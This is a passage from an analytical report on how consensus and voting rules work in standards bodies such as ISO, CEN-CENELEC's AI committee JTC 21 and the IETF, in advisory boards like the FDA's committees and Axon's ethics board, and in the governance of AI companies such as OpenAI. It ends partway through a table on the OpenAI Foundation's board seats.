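Standards organisations also bring rival groups together, but most try to work by consensus. They define consensus differently, so a draft that passes in one organisation could fail in another with the same people for and against it. Two of the cases below, an EU committee on AI standards and American talks on facial recognition, concern AI directly. The others come from internet and food standards.

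### Three rules called consensus

ISO and the IEC, which publish international standards, use the looser kind of consensus, which allows some opposition. *Measuring social consensus* (Flater, 2024), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes their rules: "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto". A committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve an objection, but they can go ahead if they fail, and they alone judge whether consensus exists.

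National members then vote on the draft. To pass, it needs two-thirds of the votes from countries that take part in the committee's work, and no more than a quarter of all votes may oppose it. Abstentions don't count, and neither do "no" votes without technical reasons.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, also combine consensus in committee with a national vote, but they take population into account. At least 55% of the members voting must vote in favour, and their countries must have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Abstentions don't count in either calculation, so they don't help to block a standard, unlike abstentions in the EU committees that vote on pesticide licences.

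The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules of the internet, has no formal membership, so it has no fixed body of voters to count. It works by "rough consensus", and the chair of each working group decides when the group has reached it. RFC 7282, an essay Pete Resnick wrote for the IETF in 2014, explains that a group must address every objection but does not have to satisfy it. Suppose an engineer objects that a new protocol would drain phone batteries. If the group tests this and finds the effect is small, the chair can declare rough consensus while the engineer still disagrees. If nobody answers the objection, there may be no rough consensus even with a hundred people in favour and five against. Flater notes that the essay doesn't override the IETF's formal rules, under which the dominant view should generally prevail.

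The same split can therefore end in several ways. Suppose that of 30 members considering a draft, 20 support it, eight oppose it and two abstain. All 30 take part in the committee's work, and all eight opponents give technical reasons.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Consensus in the strict sense (no sustained formal objection) | Fails if any one of the eight keeps objecting |
| ISO and IEC ballot | Fails, because 29% of the votes are against |
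| CEN and CENELEC weighted vote | Passes if the 20 countries have at least 65% of the voters' population |
| IETF rough consensus | Depends on whether the group has answered the objections |

The ISO and IEC ballot would have passed 20 to six if two of the eight opponents had given no technical reasons, because their votes would not have counted. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons use something close to strict consensus, under which one government can block a text.

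In practice, a few people may decide which objections count. Flater cites a case study of a Swedish committee working on ISO security standards. Most participants stayed silent, and a small group of active members decided when resistance was too strong to ignore.

### Where a draft can stall

A new ISO project needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and four or five countries must promise to supply experts. A proposal with enough votes can therefore still fail if too few countries offer experts. The experts write a working draft and the committee comments on it, sometimes over several rounds, until its leaders judge that it has reached consensus. The draft then goes to a ballot of national members. If it fails, the committee can revise it, publish it as a less authoritative document or abandon it. A draft that passes without needing technical changes skips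 the final yes-or-no ballot.

A CEN or CENELEC draft follows a similar route. The national vote takes place during the "Public Enquiry", when anyone in a member country can also comment, and a second vote, the "Formal Vote", usually follows. The European Commission also checks whether a standard written to support EU law matches that law, so a draft can win every vote and still have no legal effect.

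In the IETF, a draft can stall if no working group adopts it or if the group's chair finds no rough consensus. One member of the steering group that reviews finished documents can also hold a draft up until its authors deal with a problem, although the other members can override the hold. In 2013 a working group on video calls in browsers could not agree on which of two video formats every browser had to support. A year later it settled the dispute by requiring both, which gave browser makers more work.

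The IETF also offers evidence that consensus takes longer to reach when more money is at stake. The economist Timothy Simcoe linked a slowdown in its output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts of interest that arose as the internet became commercial. The IETF used rough consensus throughout, so the rule alone cannot explain the slowdown.

### The EU's AI standards committee

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It states them in general terms and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards". If a company follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the duties the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to find another way to show that it complies, which usually costs more.

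CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. In May 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The two organisations had already warned that the work would run into 2026, partly to "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders" (Euronews, 2025).

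In autumn 2025 their technical boards stepped in. In September they stopped the committee from starting projects that the Commission had not asked for, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation helps to produce. In October they adopted two exceptional measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025):

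- A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups, which normally write the drafts, would then see them for information and final comments.
- If a draft passed the Public Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could skip the Formal Vote. Comments from the enquiry would wait for the next version of the standard.

Several key people involved opposed this departure from the usual process, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025). CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

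The second measure may matter more than the first. Normally a country that broadly supports a draft can vote yes, attach a comment and expect the committee to deal with it before publication. If comments have to wait until after publication, a country with a serious concern has more reason to vote no. The measure could save months on drafts that nearly everyone accepts, but make disputed drafts more likely to be rejected.

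By late 2026 the committee had finished one of the standards the Commission had asked for. EN 18286 describes the internal procedures, or "quality management system", that a provider of high-risk AI needs. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

The standard on risk management was much further behind. Its drafters had hoped to finish a text by mid-December 2025, but the version for the enquiry is dated May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German standards body's page for the draft, shows that Germany's public consultation ran until 11 November 2026. CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the delayed standards available by the end of 2026. In October, European Parliament Research listed all the others as still in development.

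### How late standards moved the law

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The law's text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes a heavier burden than expected to late standards and to countries that were slow to set up their authorities. Large American and European technology firms had also lobbied for easier rules, according to media reports cited in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

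The postponement changed what happens if the committee does not finish its work. Under the original Act, the duties would have started on time anyway, so companies that wanted clear instructions had a reason to help the committee. The Commission's first proposal, in November 2025, would have delayed the duties until standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Anyone who wanted a later start could then have gained by prolonging an argument in the committee.

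The final law's fixed dates are better in this respect. But companies have now seen that late standards can help move a legal deadline, and they may expect it to happen again. No public evidence shows that anyone on the committee stalled on purpose.

### How much of the delay comes from consensus

The one finished standard gives a rough idea of where the time went.

| Stage of EN 18286 | Dates | Approximate length |
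|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to an approved project | May 2023 to September 2024 | 16 months |
| Drafting | September 2024 to November 2025 | 14 months |
| Public Enquiry, comments and approval | November 2025 to June 2026 | 7 months |
| Publication and listing in the Official Journal | June to October 2026 | 4 months |

The first date for the project comes from ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), which reported the approval in September 2024, so the approval itself may have come slightly earlier. This was also the first standard to be finished, and the others may have been delayed at different stages.

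The national vote explains little of the delay, because the whole stage that includes it took seven of the 41 months. The need for consensus could have slowed the drafting, but it is a poor explanation for the 16 months before the project began.

The timing of the law is a better explanation for the missed deadline. The Commission requested the standards before the EU had agreed the AI Act, and the final text appeared only in July 2024, about nine months before the first deadline of April 2025. If the enquiry and approval take seven months, the committee had about two months to fit its drafts to the final law. It would probably have missed the deadline under any decision rule.

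The Commission's reviews also added work. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, it checked all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together, as it told the EU's Ombudsman a year later. It had also ruled that an existing ISO and IEC standard on AI management did not meet the Act's requirements, partly because the standard uses "risk" in a different sense. In late 2025 the drafters of the cybersecurity standard were rewriting it after another Commission review.

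ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the Commission told the committee in November 2025 that a shortage of technical expertise was largely to blame. Around 200 people had registered for that meeting, so the committee didn't lack participants. But CEN and CENELEC said in slides for the Council of the European Union that many of its experts were new to drafting standards. People without drafting experience can raise objections long before they learn to write clauses that resolve them.

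The clearest sign that consensus slows drafting is in the risk management standard, whose drafters had to work through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" in late 2025. A majority could have quickly voted down many of these, but some presumably pointed out real mistakes that someone would have had to fix under any rule.

According to a blog post by adamleonsmith, the Commission was also asking for standards in areas where no established practice existed. That would slow any committee, but novelty can't fully explain the delay either, because the revision of a European cement standard has taken more than a decade, according to the same post.

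Each explanation suits the body that gives it. By pointing to a lack of experts, the Commission draws attention away from its early request and its demands for changes. CEN and CENELEC can present slowness as a result of including everyone. Outsiders can't easily check these explanations because the committee shares its minutes and list of participants only with those taking part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about this secrecy and about the influence of large technology companies. The Commission replied that it held no official statistics, but that in a survey of participants more than half of the experts came from civil society, public authorities or universities, or were independent. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to the European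 Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

On this evidence, consensus probably made drafting take longer, but an unfinished law, repeated rewriting and too few skilled drafters would have delayed the standards anyway. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months each cause added.

### Do Not Track

JTC 21 is slow, but its members are still participating. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for websites and browsers, had more trouble with Do Not Track, a signal that a browser would send to tell each website that the user did not want to be tracked. The W3C's working group on Do Not Track started in 2011.

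The signal was simple, but the group could not agree on what websites had to do when they received it. Privacy advocates wanted companies to collect less data. Advertisers were more willing to stop personalising adverts than to stop collecting the data behind them.

W3C prefers decisions that nobody formally objects to, but it lets chairs proceed despite dissent. In July 2013, the chairs of its Do Not Track working group compared the written objections to each option and rejected the advertisers' proposal. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher, resigned from the group that month, frustrated by the lack of progress. The Digital Advertising Alliance, the main industry coalition, left in September. The remaining members kept drafting the standard, but W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work.

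The chairs could settle disputes without unanimity, but this failed because websites could ignore the signal and tracking continued while the group argued. The advertisers therefore had little to lose by leaving.

### The facial recognition talks

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, began talks on commercial facial recognition in February 2014. It invited companies, trade associations and privacy groups to agree on a voluntary code of conduct. The NTIA ran the meetings but did not decide the outcome, and the talks had no voting threshold for settling disputes.

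In June 2015, nine privacy and consumer groups together walked out of talks on facial recognition. They had asked whether a company should need permission before using the technology to identify a stranger by name on a public street. By their account, no company or trade association in the talks would agree to such a requirement, even as a general principle.

The companies and trade associations continued the talks and produced a set of recommended practices in June 2016. These encouraged companies to be open about their use of facial recognition but did not require them to get anyone's consent. The remaining participants agreed only after the main opponents had left, and the text omitted the protection those opponents cared about most.

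The Forest Stewardship Council requires a majority in each of three chambers, and under that rule the remaining companies could not have passed the text alone. But the United States might then have had no code, leaving companies free to use the technology as they liked.

### The ractopamine vote

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, tries to reach consensus but can vote by simple majority when that fails. For years its members disagreed about ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. A scientific committee had proposed limits on how much ractopamine could remain in meat, and the draft had been at the last stage since 2008. The United States wanted the limits, while the EU, China and Russia opposed them.

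In July 2012 the Commission passed the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would have failed.

The EU and China kept their bans, and Russia soon restricted imports of meat from animals given the drug. The EU had also kept its ban on hormone-treated meat after Codex voted 33 to 29 in 1995 to adopt limits for growth hormones in beef.

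The 2012 vote still had some effect. World Trade Organization rules favour food laws that follow Codex standards, so a government with stricter limits may have to justify them scientifically. The vote gave exporters an argument against such limits that they would have lacked after another year of deadlock. It also seems unlikely that waiting longer would have persuaded the EU, since four years of waiting had not.

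### Speed against acceptance

Consensus is supposed to take time because it requires winning over the people who will have to apply the result. Codex shows what can happen when a body votes without their support. Do Not Track and the NTIA talks were slow but did not win such people over either. In both, one side preferred the default outcome to any deal the other side would accept, and more time for discussion could not change that.

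Acceptance matters most when those who lose a vote are free to ignore the decision. AI developers could ignore a voluntary code, so a narrow vote in favour of strict testing might change very little at the companies that voted against it. The vote could still be useful if a government or a large customer later required companies to follow the code.

The EU's committee has more room to overrule objectors, because a company that dislikes a standard still has to obey the AI Act, though it can do so in another way. Governments have more power to resist. Even after the Commission has listed a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that the standard does not meet the law's requirements, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the listing. If the small drafting group settles a disputed point too quickly, the same argument could return as a formal objection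 after companies have built their procedures around the standard.

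## Advisory boards whose votes do not bind

When an advisory body splits, somebody else still makes the decision, so a tied vote does not by itself leave the default outcome in place. Deadlock therefore matters less than in a body whose approval a company needs. But whoever makes the decision can also ignore a clear majority, and members who lose that way can do little except protest in public or resign. The most detailed evidence comes from American drug regulation. AI boards provide only a few cases, and the boards at Axon and Google both collapsed.

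### How often the FDA follows its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell a new medicine. In difficult cases it can consult a committee of outside experts, which usually meets in public for a day, discusses questions that the agency writes, and votes on them. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes committees of about 11 members, including a consumer representative, who votes, and an industry representative, who does not. The agency can add specialists for a particular meeting. It doesn't have to follow the committee's vote.

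In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 advisory committee meetings from 2010 to 2021. At 219 of them, the committee voted on whether the FDA should approve a new drug. Committees favoured approval 149 times, opposed it 66 times and tied four times.

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA had followed it after one year | FDA had followed it by November 2022 |
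|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a committee later replaced by voting again on the same drug.

A negative vote often meant delay rather than refusal. By November 2022 the FDA had approved a third of the drugs committees had opposed, often years after the vote, by which time companies may have had new data. Among the drugs it approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one.

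Some of these approvals did go against the advice. Committees had voted to wait for trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results arrived. In other cases the evidence may have changed, but the agency seldom asked the committee to review the new evidence. In all six cases where a committee voted again on a drug it had opposed, it supported the drug. An AI company that adds safeguards after a negative vote would also have to choose between asking its board to vote again and treating the old vote as out of date.

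Ties were rare. Daval and colleagues found five, including one on a new use for an existing drug, and the FDA approved four of them. If approval had been up to the committees, each tie would have kept the product or the new use off the market.

Across all types of question, the FDA's actions matched 88% of votes. This doesn't show that the votes caused the actions. Daval and colleagues note that advisers may predict what the agency was going to do anyway, or that the agency may organise a meeting to favour the answer it wants.

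### What a split vote tells the person who decides

Under a binding majority rule, a 4–3 vote has the same effect as a 7–0 vote. To someone taking advice, they mean very different things. Suppose half of all AI models are dangerous, and each of seven advisers independently judges a model correctly 70% of the time. If *y* advisers vote for release and *n* vote against, the odds that the model is safe are

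(0.7 / 0.3)^(*y* − *n*)

| Vote on release | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| 4–3 in favour | 70% |
| 5–2 in favour | 93% |
| 6–1 in favour | 99% |
| 7–0 in favour | 99.7% |

A 4–3 vote gives a chief executive no more guidance than one adviser's opinion, because the other six votes cancel out. A chief executive who hears only that "the board recommended release" cannot tell how close the vote was.

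The FDA seems to give more weight to larger majorities. Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou report in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* that it followed 97.4% of unanimous recommendations and 81.8% of those with a smaller majority. Part of this gap probably arises because committees are more likely to be unanimous in easy cases, and the FDA is more likely to agree with them.

Some people think yes-or-no votes get too much attention. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, proposed moving away from what he called "gladiator votes" and towards discussion, according to Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?*. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that other FDA officials defended the votes because they make a committee's view clear. Votes also make it easier for outsiders to see when the agency has gone against its advisers.

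The calculation in the table fails if members copy each other. If the first three advisers vote for release and the other four follow them regardless of their own views, a 7–0 vote reflects only three independent opinions. The chance that the model is safe is then 93%, rather than the 99.7% that seven independent votes would give.

### Voting one at a time or all at once

Until 2007, FDA committee members voted aloud, one after another. Of 38 such votes Urfalino and Costa collected, 17 were unanimous. The FDA worried that early votes created "momentum", and that remarks during the voting could change how later voters understood the question. From 30 July 2007, members voted by raising their hands at the same time, and in 2009 voting machines replaced the show of hands. Members still state their votes publicly afterwards and can explain them.

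Newham and Midjord (2020), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how often members had followed earlier voters. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Far fewer did so, because earlier votes often agreed with what a member already thought or showed no clear trend. On average, 9% of votes under the old method were herd votes, or about one vote on a committee of eleven, which is enough to reverse a 6–5 result. Temporary members herded more than regular ones.

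Chan and Markou think the change did more than stop members copying each other's votes. They studied transcripts from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. After the change, the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%, or to 32% after adjusting for differences between the meetings. Members also discussed more varied topics, shared the speaking time more equally, and directed more of their questions to each other. Chan and Markou think this is because members who can't watch their colleagues vote have to find out beforehand what they know. In their model, broader discussion accounts for about half of the fall in unanimity. However, the causation may partly run the other way, since members who already disagree may raise more topics.

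The committees' advice seems to have improved. Under the old method, 6 of the 70 drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. Among drugs that the FDA approved without a "boxed warning", which it uses for severe risks, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%. Committees had not simply become stricter, because they recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it.

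Every committee switched at the same time, so Chan and Markou had no control group. The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest in the same period. Newer drugs had less time to receive a boxed warning or be withdrawn. When Chan and Markou adjusted for this, the fall in new boxed warnings remained statistically significant, but the fall in withdrawals did not.

*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that, on a panel that reviewed heart devices from 1997 to 2005, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whichever voting method the panel used. If later members were just joining the majority, the opposite should have happened. But the study excluded unanimous votes, where herding would have been most complete.

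Urfalino and Costa add that the FDA changed two things at once. Under the old method, members voted and explained their votes at the same time, so two members who both said yes could mean slightly different things. Now members must all answer the same question before they qualify their answers. In a later version of the paper, *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), they argue that people have underestimated the effect of ending oral voting.

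A release committee could easily copy this procedure by discussing a model first and then voting simultaneously. The change would matter most where junior staff now vote after their managers.

### Overruling the committee, or not asking it

In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although 10 of 11 advisory committee members had voted against it. Several members resigned, according to Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the study by Daval and colleagues, told *The New York Times* that it might be the worst FDA approval he could remember. In 2023 the same committee voted 6–0 in favour of another Alzheimer's drug.

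An agency can avoid overruling its advisers by not consulting them. At the FDA, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to an advisory committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of earlier research, interprets the agency's reluctance to reconvene committees before controversial reversals as a way to protect its reputation. That may be right, but meetings also take a lot of work, and the figures don't show why the FDA consulted committees less often.

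In 2025 the FDA went against its advisory committees' votes after three of seven meetings, compared with 16% of the time from 2020 to 2024, according to figures from the bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The FDA approved two drugs that committees had opposed and rejected one that a committee had supported. Seven meetings are too few to prove that its attitude changed, because at the earlier rate, three or more disagreements in seven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

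The interruption in meetings was a clearer change. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings about individual drugs, which he thought were redundant. He later appeared to retreat from this, but no committee considered a drug application between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. McKenzie reports in *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* that advisers voted that day 6–3 against one cancer drug and 7–1 for a new use of another. The agency had also tried a different format in summer 2025, holding expert panels on antidepressants in pregnancy and on hormone therapy, which critics called one-sided.

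Meetings became more frequent after the FDA's leadership changed in spring 2026, but they didn't always settle much. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reports that in July a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or worked. Outside advisers are therefore not always the more cautious side. Later that summer, a committee voted 10–3 for a melanoma treatment whose main trial the FDA's own reviewers had called uninterpretable. The agency then missed its deadline for a decision, according to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA's bid to renew trust*. On 30 September, the FDA (2026) began a national search to fill committee vacancies.

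A company could bypass an advisory AI board in the same way, by consulting it only on models where the company expects the board to agree. A charter can reduce this risk by listing the releases on which the company must consult the board, and by requiring the company to explain publicly when it rejects the board's advice.

### The two bird-flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises the US government on research that others could misuse. In 2011 it considered two papers on H5N1 bird flu, a virus that has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads between people. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but withhold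 the details that would let someone repeat the work. Both journals delayed publication, although the advice did not bind them.

In March 2012 the board met again to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's. The government accepted the advice, and both papers appeared within three months.

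Members had changed their minds for several reasons. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died from the virus. Members heard more about how knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in the wild. The compromise had also failed, because nobody had found a workable way to give the full details only to the researchers and officials who needed them. Members who would have preferred restricted access now had to choose between publishing everything and publishing very little.

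The board's public statement gave the 12–6 count, so the government and the public knew that a third of the members disagreed. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers in a way that favoured publication. The letter soon became public, and the agency rejected his complaint. Daval and colleagues raise a similar possibility about the FDA, and a vote count alone can't settle the question in either case.

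If the board had needed unanimity to change its advice, its recommendation to withhold Fouchier's details would have stood. Publishing the methods was irreversible, as releasing a model's weights is, and that is a reason to require more than a bare majority. The motion received 12 of 18 votes, exactly two-thirds, so it would have passed under a two-thirds rule but failed under a three-quarters rule.

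### Axon and Google

In spring 2022 Axon asked its ethics board about a limited pilot of Taser-armed drones for police. The board voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan for drones in schools, and nine board members resigned over it. Schuett and colleagues count eleven members at that point, although twelve had voted on the pilot. Axon paused the project within days of the announcement.

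The chief executive announced a more ambitious version of the idea despite the vote. Many other people also criticised the plan, so it is hard to tell how much the members' protest contributed to the pause. Later that year Axon announced a new advisory council, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Most of Axon's board resigned after being overruled, but only a few members of the FDA's Alzheimer's committee did. One likely reason is that the FDA had overruled its advisers on one drug among many, while Axon's members concluded that the company would not listen on the kind of question they had joined to discuss. The FDA also has a permanent system for replacing advisers, and the law requires its committees to hold open meetings.

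Google's external council lasted a week in spring 2019 and never met or voted. Thousands of employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Critics also objected to a member who headed a drone company, and another member withdrew.

A body with formal power can keep working while people argue about its membership, because its votes are still binding. An advisory body depends much more on whether people respect its members. Google could have avoided some of the trouble by consulting staff before it announced the names, but any council broad enough to include both James and her critics might have faced the same protests.

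Even a stable advisory board can do harm if it gives false reassurance. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to do it. They also think advice is more likely to reduce risk when the board can speak directly to the company's directors, who have the power to act on it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

If Meta's Oversight Board decides by majority that a particular post should stay up or come down, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta can reject as long as it responds publicly.

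In 2023 Meta's Oversight Board issued a binding ruling that Meta should remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It also made a non-binding recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), two members of Meta's Oversight Board, argue that AI companies should create similar independent bodies that make specific decisions and publish their reasons. Such a body would need funding that the company can't withdraw and members with fixed, staggered terms who can't be removed without cause. It would also need a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response to both. They report that their board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations,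 and that Meta has fully or partly adopted about 75% of the recommendations.

That last figure is the board's own count, and it doesn't show how much the recommendations mattered or how many Meta adopted only in part. A company could accept many small changes and refuse the few that would cost it money. Yoshino and Lemos also have an interest in the model's reputation, though they describe the board as "far from perfect".

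Critics of Meta's Oversight Board say it reviews too little. Users have sent it millions of appeals, and its binding power covers individual posts, not the systems that decide what people see. Meta also funds the board through a trust and can choose whether to provide more money when the current funds run out. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme and relax its rules on hateful speech. The board, which had no vote on the rules, later criticised the company for acting hastily and outside its normal procedure.

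An AI company would find this division difficult to copy. Meta can restore a post weeks later, so its board can usually review cases after the event. A decision to release a model comes before any harm, may be impossible to reverse and affects every user at once. If a charter treated each release as a single case, the board's vote would bind the AI company on its most important decisions. If it treated releases as policy, the board could only advise on them, and its binding power might cover little more than complaints about individual chatbot answers.

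## Who appoints and removes the deciders in AI companies

Whoever can replace a board's members can change its decisions without changing its voting rule. Suppose a seven-member board votes 4–3 against releasing a model, and the chief executive can replace any member. Under majority rule, he must replace one opponent with a supporter to get the release approved. If approval takes five votes, he must replace two, and if it must be unanimous, all four. A higher threshold means he must replace more people, but it doesn't stop him from replacing them. If he can also add seats, he can win 5–4 under majority rule by appointing two supporters, without removing anyone.

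OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep investors from choosing most of their directors. Their experience is direct evidence about AI companies, but it comes from only two.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. Its directors filled board vacancies themselves, and shareholders could not vote them out. They also had no duty to increase investors' profits. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

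On 17 November Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board and learned of the decision to remove Altman only shortly before the public did. Within three days it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Many employees had money at stake because they owned equity in a company worth more than $80 billion, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

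Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. (TIME counts only three directors who fired Altman, which appears to leave out Sutskever.) Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion but that his conduct had not required his removal.

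### Whether four votes out of six were too few

Requiring more than a bare majority would not reliably have prevented Altman's dismissal. Four of the six board members voted for it, which is enough under a two-thirds rule. A three-quarters rule would have required five votes and blocked it. But if Altman had been unable to vote on his own job, four votes out of five, or 80%, would have passed even a three-quarters rule. Only a rule that gave Altman or Brockman a veto would reliably have stopped the dismissal, and a board with such a rule could hardly supervise its chief executive.

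Vacancies probably mattered more than the threshold. Three directors had left earlier in 2023, and nobody had replaced them. On the previous board of nine, four votes would have been one short of a majority. In a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in 2026, Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He said he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. The voting rule did not change during that year.

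A higher threshold might have prevented the crisis by leaving Altman in office. But the directors would still have distrusted the chief executive they supervised, and four of them would still have wanted to remove him.

### Formal power without outside support

The other reading, that the directors had formal power but lacked outside support, fits the events better. Employees and Microsoft could pressure the directors into reversing their decision without going to court, because if the decision had stood, the directors would have controlled a company with few staff left to run it.

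Sutskever's testimony suggests that the directors had not prepared for this. He said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He also thought the process had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors asked employees to accept the loss of a popular chief executive without telling them what he had done, so it is hard to know how much support the board could have won. If the board had given a detailed explanation and chosen a successor whom the staff trusted, the four directors' decision to remove him might have stood. But perhaps no explanation would have persuaded employees whose shares had suddenly lost much of their expected value.

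Pressure from people with no legal right to choose OpenAI's directors led to the replacement of most of the board. A voting rule cannot prevent that. A board that expects such pressure has to win over some of the people it depends on before it votes, which is difficult to do in secret.

### OpenAI's foundation since October 2025

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation that can sell ordinary shares to investors. This legal form lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Before the change, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that sets out who chooses the directors.

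Under clause 2, the foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors as long as it holds a special class of shares. It can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not say that only the foundation can do so. The foundation's board may choose to give up the special shares. The foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' written notice before agreeing to any charter amendment that would end its sole right of appointment, but the memorandum does not require his approval.

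Investors therefore have no formal power to elect a board that favours faster releases. But many of the foundation board members who appoint the company's directors are company directors themselves. When the reorganisation took effect, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee that can halt a release, was the only member of the foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's. Clause 10 bars the committee's chair from the company's board but lets him attend its meetings. Clause 14 includes a promise that, within a year, at least one more of the foundation's existing directors would serve only on the foundation's board.

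That second separate seat can matter more than it seems. Suppose the foundation has nine directors, the company has no directors from outside the foundation, and each director votes the same way on both boards.

| Directors who serve only on the foundation's board | Company board | Majority on the company board | Most votes the other foundation directors can muster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 of 9 |
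| 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 of 9 |

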